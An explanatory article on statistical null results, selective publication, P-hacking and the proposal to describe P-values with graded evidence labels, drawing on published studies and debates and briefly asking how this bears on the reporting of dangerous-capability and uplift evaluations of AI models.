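# Graded evidence wording, unpublished null results and AI capability evaluations

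## What are null results, selective publication and graded evidence wording?

A null result is a main study finding that is not statistically significant. Researchers are less inclined to write up null results than significant ones, and journal editors also tend to prefer significant ones, so the published record on a question can differ a good deal from the research scientists did. Statisticians call this selective publication, or publication bias. In graded evidence wording, authors avoid the word "significant" and describe each statistical result on a scale from "little or no evidence" to "very strong evidence". Four researchers recommended it to ecologists and evolutionary biologists in 2021, and Amrhein and Greenland (2022), in *Rewriting results in the language of compatibility*, suggested that it could help get more null results published.

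### P-values and the 0.05 convention

Several trials have compared elastic and inelastic bandages for leg ulcers. The medical statistician Martin Bland uses three of them as an illustration in *Introduction to Statistics for Research*, a set of University of York course notes. In the trial by Gould and colleagues, the percentage healed was 20 points higher with elastic bandages. That would be a large difference if it were real, but ulcers heal or fail to heal for many reasons, and two small groups of patients can differ by 20 points by chance alone.

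To judge how easily luck could produce a 20-point gap, a statistician first assumes that the two bandages work equally well in the whole population of patients. This assumption is called the null hypothesis. The P-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis and the calculation's other assumptions hold. For the Gould trial it is 0.2, so if the bandages were equally good, about one in five trials of this size would still show a gap of 20 points or more in either direction.

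A P-value is calculated by assuming that the bandages are equally good, so it is a mistake, though a common one, to read P = 0.2 as a 20% chance that they are. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that a P-value tests the whole statistical model at once, including the assumption that nobody chose which analysis to present after seeing the results. A very small P-value means that the data fit the model badly, but it does not identify which part of the model is wrong.

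Bland also gives a 95% confidence interval for the difference, which for the Gould trial runs from −10.2 to +50.2 points. The interval can be read as the set of true differences that fit the data reasonably well. The values inside it, and no others, would give a P value above 0.05 if tested in place of zero.

By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when P is below 0.05. That number is a compromise with no special mathematical basis. A lower cut-off gives fewer false alarms but more missed effects, and a higher one does the reverse. Bland regards 0.05 as only a reasonable guideline. A researcher might want 0.01 for a major clinical trial that nobody could ethically repeat once doctors had adopted the winning treatment. For a first screening of possible drugs, where a compound that fails won't be tested again, 0.1 might be better.

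### Why a null result is not proof of no effect

The Gould trial produced a null result under the 0.05 convention, but it does not show that the choice of bandage makes no difference. The interval includes both zero and a 50-point advantage for elastic bandages, which would be enormous.

Another of Bland's three trials, by Callam and colleagues, found a difference of 25.5 points, with an interval from 9.3 to 41.7 and a P-value of 0.003. This estimate is close to the Gould trial's, and the whole Callam interval lies inside the Gould one. Yet only the Callam trial counts as significant, so someone who saw only the verdicts would think that the trials had disagreed. They actually differ in precision, as the margin of error in the Gould trial was nearly twice as wide.

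Statistical power is the probability that a study yields a significant result if an effect of a stated size exists. Small studies have low power. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, describe a trial of two treatments for bleeding veins that enrolled 100 patients, although the investigators had calculated that they needed 1,800. The trial had a 5% chance of a significant result even if the difference that the investigators cared about was real. The result was null, and the investigators concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although the confidence interval allowed for a difference of up to 20 percentage points in cure rates.

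Null results of this kind are still useful because other researchers can pool them. Altman and Bland cite an overview of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs, mostly streptokinase, given after a heart attack. Only five found a statistically significant effect, so the other 19 were null results in the sense used here. Pooling all 24 trials showed that the drugs cut deaths by 22%.

### Selective publication and P-hacking

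Selective publication means deciding whether to publish a study, or one of the outcomes measured in it, based on what it found. Besides withholding information, it biases the published record. *Heterogeneity estimates in a biased world* explains that samples that happen to overestimate an effect tend to have lower P-values than samples that underestimate it. These errors would roughly cancel if every study were published, but when significant studies are more likely to be published, overestimates accumulate in the journals.

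The distortion can be large, as the bandage example shows. A trial as imprecise as Gould's reaches P < 0.05 only if the observed difference is about 30 points or more. If the true advantage of elastic bandages is 20 points, about one such trial in four will be significant, and nearly all of those will overstate the advantage by at least half. A reader who could find only the significant trials would conclude that elastic bandages are far better than they are, even if no trial contained an error.

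P-hacking is a different practice with a similar result. Head, Holman and colleagues (2015), in *The Extent and Consequences of P-Hacking in Science*, define it as collecting or selecting data or analyses until nonsignificant results become significant. A researcher might drop some outliers, split the sample by age, or measure several outcomes and report only the one that worked. *The psychology of experimental psychologists* gives a small example in which a team tests four correlations, none of them real. If the tests are independent, the chance that all four stay above P = 0.05 is 0.95⁴, or about 0.815. The team therefore has about an 18.5% chance of at least one "significant" finding before it adjusts any data or analyses.

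The two practices often occur together, since a researcher who expects journals to reject a null result has a reason to look for a significant one, but they are worth distinguishing. Outsiders can read a published P-hacked study, but its P-value is misleading. They have no access to an unpublished study, even though its analysis may be faultless. The people responsible can also differ. *Examining publication bias* points out that authors, editors and reviewers can all keep a null result out of a journal, whereas only the researchers can P-hack, though an editor or reviewer may encourage them.

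Pre-registration is a public, dated record of a study and its planned analysis, made before the results are known. It makes p-hacking easier to detect and shows that a study was planned even if its results are never published. With a Registered Report, the journal accepts the article based on its question and methods before the results exist, so the results cannot affect the decision.

### The proposal to grade the evidence

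Graded wording began as an alternative to testing with an arbitrary cut-off, which remained the standard way to report findings after decades of criticism. In *Rewriting results sections in the language of evidence*, Muff, Nilsen and colleagues (2021) objected to this "black-or-white" testing and suspected that scientists kept to it partly because they did not know of a suitable replacement. They proposed graded wording as a simple replacement that was already in use elsewhere. Medical statisticians had suggested such language before, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments, has comparable graded phrases.

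The scale comes from Bland's textbook *An Introduction to Medical Statistics*. Bland's course notes have nearly the same scale, but the middle band is "evidence" rather than the ecologists' "moderate evidence". In *The evidence contained in the p-value is context-dependent*, Hartig and Barraquand (2022) observe that the bands give verbal labels to the stars that many scientists already print beside their P-values.

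| P-value | Proposed wording | Common star notation | Verdict at the 0.05 cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.1 | Little or no evidence | ns | Not significant |
| 0.05 to 0.1 | Weak evidence | A dot | Not significant |
| 0.01 to 0.05 | Moderate evidence | One star | Significant |
| 0.001 to 0.01 | Strong evidence | Two stars | Significant |
| Below 0.001 | Very strong evidence | Three stars | Significant |

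One of the four authors, the ecologist and statistician Robert O'Hara, gave a short example of the rewriting in a blog post, *Why p-values should be interpreted as more than p-values* (2021). The original sentence is "The effect of x on y was significant (P = 0.03)." O'Hara rewrites it to state that there is "(only) moderate evidence" that x has a positive (or negative) effect on y, with the estimated effect in brackets next to the P-value. The new version adds the direction and size of the effect.

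In O'Hara's example, graded wording tones down a significant result. Applied to the Gould trial, the same method would change "healing did not differ significantly between the bandages (P = 0.2)" to something like "there was little or no evidence that elastic bandages heal more ulcers (difference 20 points, 95% interval −10 to 50, P = 0.2)". The phrase "little or no evidence" is hardly more encouraging than "did not differ significantly". Most of the improvement comes from adding the difference and its interval, which an author could report with either wording.

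The benefit of graded wording is clearest just above the significance cut-off. The York notes criticise authors for reporting both P = 0.06 and P = 0.6 as "not significant", although the first is some evidence of an effect, if rather weak, and the second is very little. The graded scale gives them different labels. But three of its five bands divide results that were already significant, and every P-value above 0.1 gets the same label. When no effect exists and the test's assumptions hold, P-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about 95% of the null results from such tests would get that label.

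O'Hara called the proposal a small but useful step in how scientists communicate P-values. Measey teaches it, with caveats, in *The Results*, a chapter of a writing guide for biologists. *Persistent loss of animal diversity on a rocky shore over nine decades* uses the same vocabulary for a Bayesian analysis, but sets its own cut-offs and does not base the labels on P-values. Others reject the scale. Lakens (2021) argues in *Why p-values should be interpreted as p-values* that no P-value should be given a label such as "weak" or "strong", because the strength of the evidence also depends on the power of the test.

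### Tests of dangerous AI capabilities

AI developers also produce results like these outside the journals. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help people do, something that could cause severe harm, such as making a biological weapon. Many of these evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks for the model. An uplift study is an experiment that measures how much a model helps people by comparing those who have it with those who do not, and who may have only an internet search. Like the bandage trials, it compares two groups and can miss a large effect if it has few participants. Developers publish safety test results in a model report, also called a system card or model card, which is released with the model. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for such reports, mentions as an example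 a controlled trial of AI help with acquiring and planning bioweapons, which Anthropic described in the report on its Claude 4 models. Developers also have internal models, which they train or use without releasing them to the public, and some developers let a third-party evaluator, an outside organisation, test their models or practices.

In medicine, a null result is often a disappointment, but an AI developer usually welcomes one in an uplift study. The developer also usually decides whether to release it. Does graded wording change which results get published? Could it also apply to results that a company has not released?

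## How many null results go unpublished, and where are they lost?

A null result can be lost at several points. The researchers may keep analysing the data until something is significant, never write the paper, or write it and not submit it. An editor can reject it without sending it to reviewers, or the reviewers can advise against it. The best evidence comes from survey experiments in the social sciences, where about four in five null results had not appeared in a journal by the time they were checked. Most of those were lost before reaching an editor, because the researchers never wrote them up.

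### Why the count needs a list of studies begun

Nobody can work out how many null results are missing from published articles alone. In 1959 Sterling found that 97% of the articles using significance tests in four psychology journals favoured the hypothesis under test. A similar count in 2010 found over 92% in psychology and psychiatry, according to *Preventing the ends from justifying the means*. These shares are implausibly high, because *The effect of manuscript characteristics on quality assessment of scientific manuscripts* puts the average power of psychology studies well below 50%.

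The same percentage of significant results in journals can leave very different numbers of null results unpublished. Suppose 100 studies each have a 50% chance of a significant result, which is generous, and about 50 get one. The published literature could then reach 90% significant results in two simple ways. Journals could publish all 50 significant studies and only five or six of the others, leaving about 44 null results unpublished. Or researchers could p-hack 40 of the null results into significant ones and publish all 100 studies, leaving none unpublished.

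Telling these cases apart requires a full list of the studies begun, drawn up before anyone knew the results. Funders, ethics committees and trial registries hold such lists, and drug regulators see trials that never reach a journal.

The list of studies also has to start early. *Extent of publication bias in different categories of research cohorts* combines reviews comparing the odds of publication for significant or positive results with the odds for other results. In four groups of studies followed from their beginning, the odds were 2.54 times as high for significant or important results. In another review, which shares three of those groups, the ratio was 3.90. When researchers started from conference abstracts, it was only 1.28. Many researchers have presumably dropped their null results before the conference, so a count that starts from abstracts misses those losses.

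### Null results that disappear during analysis

In *Star Wars*, Brodeur, Lé and colleagues (2016) looked for traces of P-hacking in about 50,000 tests from three leading economics journals. They found plenty of P-values above 0.25, unusually few between 0.25 and 0.10, and a hump just below 0.05.

The missing results were near misses, which a researcher can most easily push under the significance threshold by choosing another reasonable-looking analysis. Selective publication should produce a different pattern. If journals prefer low P-values, they should be more likely to publish a result at P = 0.15 than one at P = 0.30, so the shortage should be worst among the highest P-values.

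To estimate how many results had moved, the economists assumed a distribution of test results before selection. They then fitted as much of the published pattern as selection could explain if stronger results were never less likely to be published, and counted the excess that remained. In the 2013 working paper version of *Star Wars*, this excess was about 8% of results with P-values between roughly 0.05 and 0.0001, or 15% to 20% if every article counted equally. The method cannot rule out that journals also favor precisely estimated zeros, which would raise the number of very high P-values and leave a similar valley. The economists doubted this because few articles in their sample had such a zero as the central finding.

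These figures are for single tests, and the median article contained 58 of them, so they do not give the share of whole studies that changed from null to significant. Surveys give some idea of what researchers do, though people may under-report it. In *Unpacking p-Hacking and Publication Bias*, Brodeur, Carrell and colleagues (2023) asked 561 economists about their practices over the previous five years, and 143 completed the survey. Of these, 24% said they had changed a hypothesis to fit the results better, and 17% said they had excluded or recategorised data after looking at the effect of doing so. 46% said they had reported only some of the outcomes they explored, which can be innocent because papers have limited space.

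### Studies that nobody writes up

The clearest evidence on whole studies comes from Time-sharing Experiments for the Social Sciences (TESS), a programme that runs survey experiments on representative samples of American adults. Researchers compete for places, and reviewers assess each proposal before any data exist. Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014), in *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, took all 249 experiments from 2002 to 2012 in the programme's archive and searched for the resulting papers. When they found none, they emailed the researchers. They could use 221 of the experiments.

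TESS requires adequate statistical power, so small samples should not be the main reason for its null results. Franco and colleagues called a result strong if the tests supported all or most of the hypotheses, null if most were unsupported, and mixed otherwise.

| Result | Experiments | No manuscript | Manuscript, not published | Published | Published, as a share of manuscripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
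| Null | 48 | 31 | 7 | 10 | 59% |
| Mixed | 82 | 10 | 32 | 40 | 56% |
| Strong | 91 | 4 | 31 | 56 | 64% |

Overall, 21% of the null results and 62% of the strong ones were published. Little of that gap arose after the manuscripts were written, as the last column shows. If researchers had written up null results as often as strong ones, and 59% of the null manuscripts had still been published, about 56% of the null results would have appeared. If they had written up no more null results, but those manuscripts had been published as often as the strong ones, the figure would have been only 23%.

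This does not rule out bias by the journals. With only 17 null manuscripts, a fairly large editorial preference could go unnoticed, and authors may have written up only the null results with the best chance of publication. The middle column also combines rejected papers with papers that nobody had submitted. Some of the missing results may only have been delayed, because more than a third of the 249 experiments dated from 2010 or later and the archive search ended in January 2014. However, null results were still less likely to be written up after Franco and colleagues adjusted for date, discipline and the researchers' publication records.

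Twenty-six researchers gave detailed reasons for not writing up a null result. Fifteen believed theirs had no chance of publication, including one who called it "an interesting null finding". Nine had moved on to other projects. The other two eventually published papers that supported their original hypotheses, using smaller and less representative samples, so the literature contains their positive findings but omits their null results on the same questions.

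Franco and colleagues classified results as null from the researchers' own descriptions of their findings, without reanalysing the data. They explained in their presentation of the study that publication depends on how authors perceive and frame a result. On that view, graded wording could affect whether a result is published only by changing the researcher's opinion of it before the paper is written.

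### Papers that authors keep back

Some researchers do write the paper but don't submit it, or stop work because they expect a rejection. In the survey by Brodeur, Carrell and colleagues, 30% of economists had stopped a study after a null result in the previous five years, and 27% had withheld a paper. On a scale from 1 to 10, they rated the influence of statistical significance on editors and reviewers at 8 on average. Those who gave higher ratings were more likely to have dropped or withheld a study.

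An experiment with clinical psychologists suggests why null results put researchers off. Schiekiera, Eichel and colleagues (2025), in *Publication Bias in Academic Decision-Making in Clinical Psychology*, showed 303 researchers 16 invented abstracts. The abstracts varied independently in whether their results were significant and whether they agreed with the hypothesis or contradicted it. The researchers quickly judged how likely each abstract was to be submitted, read or cited, and then had time to reconsider.

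They rated the nonsignificant abstracts lower on all of these and rarely changed their minds. They did not rate abstracts lower when the results contradicted the hypothesis. Schiekiera told the Association for Psychological Science, in *Are Psychological Scientists Overvaluing Significance?*, that the team had expected the hypothesis to matter more. Researchers seem willing to accept a result that contradicts their hypothesis as long as it is significant. But the abstracts were invented, and a researcher who has spent two years on a real study might decide differently.

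*The state of null results* (Emery, O'Donnell and Dhand, 2025), the newest large survey, covers many more fields. The publisher Springer Nature collected answers from 11,069 researchers between November 2024 and January 2025. Of all respondents, 85% thought it important to share null results. Among those who had obtained null results, 68% had shared them in some form, but only 30% had submitted any to a journal. Respondents worried about their reputations and about rejection, and many did not know where to send such a paper. Only 15% knew of a journal that actively encouraged null results. Among those who had published a null result, 72% reported benefits and 20% reported harm, such as damage to their career prospects.

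This 30% is a share of researchers, so it can't be compared with the TESS figures. A researcher who submitted one of ten null results counts as having submitted. Springer Nature also defined a null result as one that does not confirm the hypothesis, but whether a result confirmed the hypothesis made no difference in the experiment with clinical psychologists.

### What editors and reviewers do

Many of these researchers may be too pessimistic about journals. The Association for Psychological Science says that editors are just as likely to accept nonsignificant results, and cites four studies, all from medicine. One of them, *Publication bias in editorial decision making* (Olson, Rennie and colleagues, 2002), followed controlled trials submitted to the journal *JAMA* between 1996 and 1999. After adjustment for study quality and other characteristics, the odds of publication were 1.30 times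 as high for positive results, with a 95% interval from 0.87 to 1.96. Like the Gould bandage trial, this null result doesn't rule out a large effect, since the interval includes nearly doubled odds for positive trials.

Senn, Berger and Roger (2012) point out in *Misunderstanding publication bias* that even identical acceptance rates for positive and null studies would not show that editors are impartial. An editor might accept positive studies that score at least 5 out of 10 for quality but require a 7 from null ones. If authors know this and submit only studies that meet the threshold, the editor will accept every submission and look impartial. The bias would show up only in the quality of the submissions. Olson and colleagues adjusted for quality, which helps to the extent that their indicators capture what editors care about.

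Brodeur, Carrell and colleagues followed papers through one economics journal, the *Journal of Human Resources*. They examined the P-values of the main results in 543 papers submitted between 2013 and 2018. The P-values already bunched around the 10% and 5% thresholds when the papers arrived, although most of the formal tests no longer detected the bunching once the economists corrected for rounded numbers. Some of the papers had probably been submitted to other journals first, so earlier reviewers may have influenced them.

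The editors did not seem to favour results that had only just reached significance. Near the 10% threshold, results were 12 to 14 percentage points more likely to be significant in papers that the editors rejected without review than in papers that they sent to reviewers. Reviewers did seem to favour such results. Near the 5% threshold, results were about 5 points more likely to be significant in papers with a mildly favourable review, and 8 points more likely in papers with a strongly favourable one, than in papers that the reviewer wanted to reject. The P-values for both differences are between 0.05 and 0.1, which is weak evidence on the graded scale.

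The two tendencies roughly cancelled, and accepted and rejected papers looked alike near the 5% threshold, give or take about 8 points. Rejection also didn't seem to keep null results in particular from being published. About 59% of the rejected papers were published in other journals, and those that never were had somewhat more p-values just under 0.05 than those that were.

However, this comparison covers only P-values close to a threshold, from about 0.024 to 0.097 in the 5% case. It therefore excludes clear null results, such as a main result with P = 0.6. The journal's editors and reviewers could be much harder on papers with such results, and these figures would not show it.

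*Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (European Association of Science Editors [EASE], 2010) summarises an earlier experiment in medicine, in which Emerson, Warme and colleagues tested reviewers on a clear null result. They wrote two versions of an invented paper about a well-designed clinical trial, one with a positive main finding and one with no difference between the treatments. They randomly assigned one version to each of 238 reviewers at two orthopaedic journals, and 210 returned reviews.

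Reviewers recommended publication 97.3% of the time for the positive version and 80.0% for the null version. Emerson and colleagues had planted errors in both, and reviewers found an average of 0.85 in the null version and 0.41 in the positive one. Reviewers of the null version also gave the methods section a lower score, 7.53 against 8.24, although it was identical in both versions. Reviewers apparently look harder for faults when they don't like the result.

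A small difference in approval rates grows when a paper needs more than one approval. If a journal requires two independent reviewers to approve, the positive version passes about 95% of the time and the null version, which each reviewer approves 80% of the time, passes 64% of the time. The study used one invented paper in one specialty, so the size of the gap may not carry over to other fields. But it shows that reviewers can penalise a null result when nothing else about the paper differs, which comparisons of ordinary submissions can't establish.

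An older survey of psychologists, described in *Negativland*, also conflicts with the TESS pattern. Coursol and Wagner asked members of the American Psychological Association who studied therapy outcomes what had happened to their work. The members had submitted 82% of the studies in which clients improved and 43% of those in which clients did not, and 66% and 22% of all such studies, respectively, were published. These figures imply that about 80% of the positive submissions were published, compared with about half of the others. In TESS, submitted manuscripts had similar success rates whatever their results. The therapy figures depend on what researchers remembered and chose to report, whereas Franco and colleagues began with a complete list, so their figures are more reliable for the experiments they cover. Journals may have caused more of the loss in other fields or earlier decades.

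### How the losses inflate published effects

The publication rates in TESS can be used to estimate how much this kind of selection distorts a literature. Suppose many teams test the same programme, which truly raises some outcome by 10 points, and each team's estimate has a standard error of 5.1 points. An estimate must then exceed 10 points (1.96 × 5.1) to be significant, and about half of the estimates will. If the errors are normally distributed, the significant estimates average 14.1 points and the null ones 5.9.

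If 60% of the significant studies and 20% of the null ones are published, roughly as in TESS, three-quarters of the published studies will be significant. The published average will be 0.75 × 14.1 + 0.25 × 5.9, or about 12 points, which overstates the true effect by a fifth. With a true effect of 5 points, the published average would be about 6.9, nearly 40% too high. If the programme had no effect, the errors in the two directions would cancel in the average, but about 14% of the published studies would be significant instead of 5%.

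Real gaps can be much larger. Brodeur, Carrell and colleagues cite DellaVigna and Linos's comparison of trials of "nudges", small changes meant to influence behaviour, such as a reworded letter. The average effect was 8.7 percentage points in trials published in academic journals and 1.4 points in larger trials run by "nudge units", teams that test such changes for governments. In the simple model above, a three-to-one difference in publication rates can't inflate an average by much more than 40%. A sixfold gap must therefore involve much stronger selection or P-hacking, or real differences between the nudges the two groups tested.

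## Can a P-value be called weak or strong evidence?

Statisticians began arguing about this within days of the ecologists' proposal. Both sides accept that, all else being equal, a lower P-value means more evidence against the null hypothesis. But the same P-value can be weak evidence for an effect in a small study and strong evidence against it in a large one, so a label based on the P-value alone will sometimes mislead.

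### The case for graded labels

Under the 0.05 convention, a study with P = 0.049 counts as having found an effect and a study with P = 0.051 does not, although their data may be almost identical. In the standard procedure, which Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson formalised in the 1930s, a researcher states a null hypothesis and an alternative, calculates P, and accepts the alternative if P is low enough. O'Hara presents graded wording as a change to only the last step, where the researcher describes the evidence for the alternative and does not have to accept or reject it. The graded scale also has cut-offs, but crossing 0.05 changes "moderate" to "weak", a much smaller drop than from an effect to no effect.

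Calling a P-value weak or strong evidence makes sense only if P-values track some independent measure of evidence. The usual candidate is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as probable the data are under one hypothesis as under another. Amrhein and Greenland point out that P-values and likelihood ratios are closely related in ordinary cases. Suppose z is the estimated effect divided by its standard error. If errors are normally distributed, the data are e^(z²/2) times as probable under the effect size that fits them best as under no effect. Since z also determines P, each P-value corresponds to one ratio, which rises smoothly as P falls, with no jump at 0.05. The ratio is about 4 for P = 0.1, 7 for P = 0.05, 28 for P = 0.01 and 224 for P = 0.001.

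These figures tend to overstate the evidence for an effect because they use the effect size that turned out to fit the data best. An effect size chosen before seeing the data would fit no better, and usually worse.

Amrhein and Greenland also see the vagueness of the word "evidence" as an advantage, because terms such as "significance" and "confidence" suggest a mathematical rigour that real data, especially observational data, seldom justify. Despite their objections to the proposal, they think it would do more good than harm in practice.

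### The same P-value in studies of different power

Lakens rejects the labels altogether. Following the statistician Richard Royall, Lakens argues that evidence always compares two hypotheses. A P-value of 0.001 counts against the null hypothesis because such low values are more common when there is a real effect than when there is none. Rarity alone can't be the reason, since a P-value very close to 0.999 is just as improbable as one very close to 0.001 if there is no effect.

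A real effect produces low P-values more often than no effect does, and how much more often depends on the study's power. With low power, a real effect produces P-values across most of the range. With 99% power, it nearly always produces very low ones, so a middling P-value is evidence against the effect.

For a two-sided test with normal errors, let δ be the true effect divided by the standard error. A given P-value is then e^(−δ²/2) × cosh(δz) times as probable under that effect as under no effect, where z is the test statistic and cosh(δz) is the average of e^(δz) and e^(−δz). Lakens's example is P = 0.168, for which z is 1.38. At 50% power, δ is 1.96 and the ratio is 0.147 × 7.49, or 1.1 to 1 in favour of the effect. At 99% power, δ is 4.29 and the ratio is about 0.019, or 53 to 1 in favour of no effect.

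The same formula gives a ratio for an example from each band of the graded scale:

| P-value | Graded label | With 50% power | With 99% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.168 | Little or no evidence | 1.1 to 1 for the effect | 53 to 1 for no effect |
| 0.07 | Weak evidence | 2.6 to 1 for the effect | 8 to 1 for no effect |
| 0.04 | Moderate evidence | 4 to 1 for the effect | 3 to 1 for no effect |
| 0.005 | Strong evidence | 18 to 1 for the effect | 9 to 1 for the effect |
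| 0.0005 | Very strong evidence | 67 to 1 for the effect | 150 to 1 for the effect |

The third row is the most awkward for the proposal. A significant result with P = 0.04 is labelled "moderate evidence" of an effect, but in a study with 99% power it favours no effect. Statisticians call this the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox. Few studies have that much power, and P = 0.04 favours no effect only when power is above about 96%. But the label already overstates the evidence at slightly lower power. Lakens (2015) asked readers whether they would take a P-value between 0.04 and 0.05 as support for an effect if their study had 95% power. By the formula, such a value is about equally likely with and without the effect.

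The two strongest labels are more reliable. Power would have to exceed 99.9% before P = 0.005 favoured no effect. The exact ratios also depend on whether the researcher predicted the direction of the effect, which a two-sided P-value does not reflect. Counting a correct prediction roughly doubles the support for the effect in most of these cases. Lakens's three comparisons become 2.2 to 1 for the effect, 26 to 1 against it and 1.5 to 1 against it, so each still favours the same hypothesis.

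The same study can have both high and low power, because power depends on the assumed effect size. The Gould bandage trial had about 50% power to detect a 30-point advantage and about 99% power to detect a 66-point one. Its estimate of 20 points is 2.3 times as probable if the true advantage is 20 points as if it is zero, but about 12 times as probable if the true advantage is zero as if it is 60 points. The trial is therefore slight evidence for a moderate advantage and fairly good evidence against a huge one, and no single label for P = 0.2 can describe both.

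### Replies to Lakens

O'Hara answered that the alternative hypothesis is usually clear in practice, even when unstated, and that the proposal's examples all describe evidence for or against an effect. That supplies a second hypothesis, but an imprecise one, because "x affects y" covers effects of every size and the ratios above depend on the size.

Muff and colleagues also replied to Lakens in the journal. They did not intend the boundaries between the labels as strict cut-offs, and they thought few researchers in applied fields would treat P = 0.001 and P = 0.999 as equivalent. Hartig and Barraquand quote this reply and say that it may be true but does not address the dependence on power. P = 0.04 can be evidence for or against the null hypothesis depending on the study's power, and softening the boundaries between bands does not change that.

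In comments under Lakens's post, Greenland challenged Lakens's treatment of a P-value as part of a procedure for making decisions with known error rates. In the older view of Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher, a P-value describes how far one set of data departs from what a model predicts, and no alternative hypothesis is needed. Greenland suggests converting it into bits of information against the model, with the formula −log₂(P). A P-value of 0.03 gives about 5 bits, as surprising as five heads in five tosses of a fair coin. This reading is coherent, but it supports a more modest phrase than "evidence for an effect", because the bits measure how surprising the data are under the model, regardless of the alternative.

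Statisticians still disagree on this. *E-values as statistical evidence* (Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald, 2026) lists 21 properties that different schools of statistics want from a measure of evidence. Unlike a likelihood ratio, a P-value can count against a single hypothesis without a rival hypothesis. But a likelihood ratio of 10 means the same thing in a study of 20 people as in one of 200, which is not true of a P-value of 0.04.

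The second property is the one that matters for a verbal scale with fixed bands, because the bands assume that a given P-value always represents the same strength of evidence. *To P or not to P* (2013) defends P-values as evidence, but even it accepts that the relationship between the two is neither simple nor consistent. It attributes this to the nature of evidence rather than a defect in P-values. That may be right, but fixed labels still can't capture an inconsistent relationship.

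Chugg and colleagues offer another measure, the e-value, which is the payoff from a one-dollar bet against the null hypothesis. The bet is designed so that the expected payoff is at most one dollar if the hypothesis is true. The chance of a payoff of $20 or more is then at most one in twenty. Researchers can multiply the payoffs from successive independent studies, as though reinvesting their winnings. However, reaching the same threshold usually takes more extreme data with an e-value than with a P-value, and two analysts can choose different bets and get different answers.

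### What readers take "strong evidence" to mean

Hartig and Barraquand worry more about readers. Researchers learn in their first statistics course that "significant" has a technical meaning and that a P-value is not the probability of an effect, but nobody has trained them to be careful with "strong evidence". If two studies both provide strong evidence for an effect, most scientists will assume that the effect is equally likely in each case.

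A P-value alone may not show how strong the evidence is. Suppose two studies both get P = 0.002, which is labelled "strong evidence", but one has 10% power and the other has 80%. By the same formula as before, the result favours the effect by about 3 to 1 in the first study and 57 to 1 in the second. A reader who began with even odds should put the probability of the effect at about 75% after the first and 98% after the second.

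The lowest band has a similar problem. In simulations by Hartig and Barraquand, which also started from even odds, the null hypothesis was more likely than not for most P-values above 0.1. A high P-value can therefore be some evidence for no effect, and describing it only as a lack of evidence hides that.

Hartig and Barraquand recommend printing the P-value as a number or calculating a Bayes factor, a likelihood ratio that averages over the effect sizes the researcher considers plausible. The researcher must therefore specify an alternative, and they acknowledge that the result depends on that choice. Mayo (2025) notes that researchers who use Bayes factors as tests also use thresholds to label evidence weak, strong or very strong, while ignoring how often the method would mislead them.

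### "No evidence" and the language of compatibility

Lakens's second example using P = 0.168 pools three identical studies that each obtained it. On the graded scale, each study alone provides little or no evidence. If all three estimates point the same way, z rises from 1.38 to 2.39 and the pooled P-value is about 0.02, which counts as "moderate evidence". The likelihood ratio for each study's own estimate over zero is 2.6 to 1, and the three ratios multiply to about 17 to 1.

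A defender can reply that three small amounts of evidence may well add up to a moderate amount. This reply works for "little evidence" but not for "no evidence", since three studies that each provide no evidence should together provide none. The ecologists use "no evidence" in their own examples, including one O'Hara quotes about an effect with P = 0.53.

Amrhein and Greenland expect readers to take that phrase to mean "there was no association". Authors already make this mistake with the usual vocabulary. For example, the investigators in the trial on bleeding veins called their two treatments equally effective. A new phrase that can be misread in the same way is unlikely to help. Amrhein and Greenland also dislike "strong evidence for", because a P-value only summarises information against the hypothesis it tests.

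They propose instead describing how compatible each possible effect is with the data, given the statistical model. Amrhein and Greenland (2018) had already suggested reading P as an index of compatibility from 0 (complete incompatibility) to 1. They call the 95% interval a compatibility interval because it contains the effects with P above 0.05.

In this language, the Gould trial's result might read, "The data are most compatible with a 20-point advantage for elastic bandages, but advantages from −10 to 50 points are also reasonably compatible with them." An advantage of 40 points is exactly as compatible with the data as no advantage, because both are 20 points from the estimate and so have P = 0.2. An author who saw that would find it hard to conclude that the bandages are equally good.

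The sentence is longer than a label and still depends on the assumptions behind the interval. Amrhein and Greenland therefore treat the interval as an indication of random noise, not a guarantee about where the truth lies. Muff, Nilsen and colleagues (2022) answered Amrhein and Greenland's letter and Hartig and Barraquand's together in *Joint reply to 'Rewriting results in the language of compatibility'*.

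### Thresholds and accountability

Another objection is that softer language makes it easier to explain away a failed test. A claim has been tested only if some result could count against it. In *Rejecting Statistical Significance Tests*, Mayo criticizes a 2019 editorial in *The American Statistician* that told researchers to stop using the term "statistically significant" and to stop sorting results into any number of categories. Some people hoped that this would remove the incentive for P-hacking. Mayo expects the opposite, because researchers would still want low P-values and critics would have no threshold, fixed in advance, to hold them to.

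Mayo's example is Scott Harkonen, the chief executive of a drug company. The company's trial had high P-values for its main outcome and ten secondary outcomes. In a press report, Harkonen announced statistically significant benefits without mentioning that they applied only to a subgroup he had found by searching the unblinded data. He was convicted over the report in 2009. His defenders later cited the American Statistical Association's 2016 statement on P-values, which warns against relying on a threshold alone, to support his reading of the data.

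Mayo's criticism applies less to graded wording than to the editorial, because graded wording keeps cut-offs and Mayo would ideally have several P-value benchmarks instead of one. But none of its bands counts as a failure. A team that planned to claim an effect only if P was below 0.05, and got P = 0.08, can write "weak evidence for an effect". This describes the data fairly but leaves out that the result missed the team's own standard. The team could report both the label and the miss. The labels also don't protect against P-hacking, because a subgroup result of P = 0.004 found after a long search still counts as "strong evidence".

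Lakens (2024) argues in *How were we supposed to move beyond p < .05* that many proposed replacements for significance tests still end in a yes-or-no decision. Lakens prefers to make that decision openly, by acting as if there is an effect until new data show otherwise and stating how often the method leads to that conclusion when there is no effect.

### How to report that an effect is small

None of the five labels means "the effect is too small to matter", which is often what a researcher with a null result would like to say. An equivalence test can support that conclusion. The researcher first decides which effects would be too small to matter. For the bandages, suppose doctors would ignore any difference of less than 10 points. The researcher then tests whether the true difference could be as low as −10 and, separately, whether it could be as high as +10. If both possibilities are rejected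 at the 5% level, the difference is probably too small to matter. Checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −10 and +10 gives the same answer.

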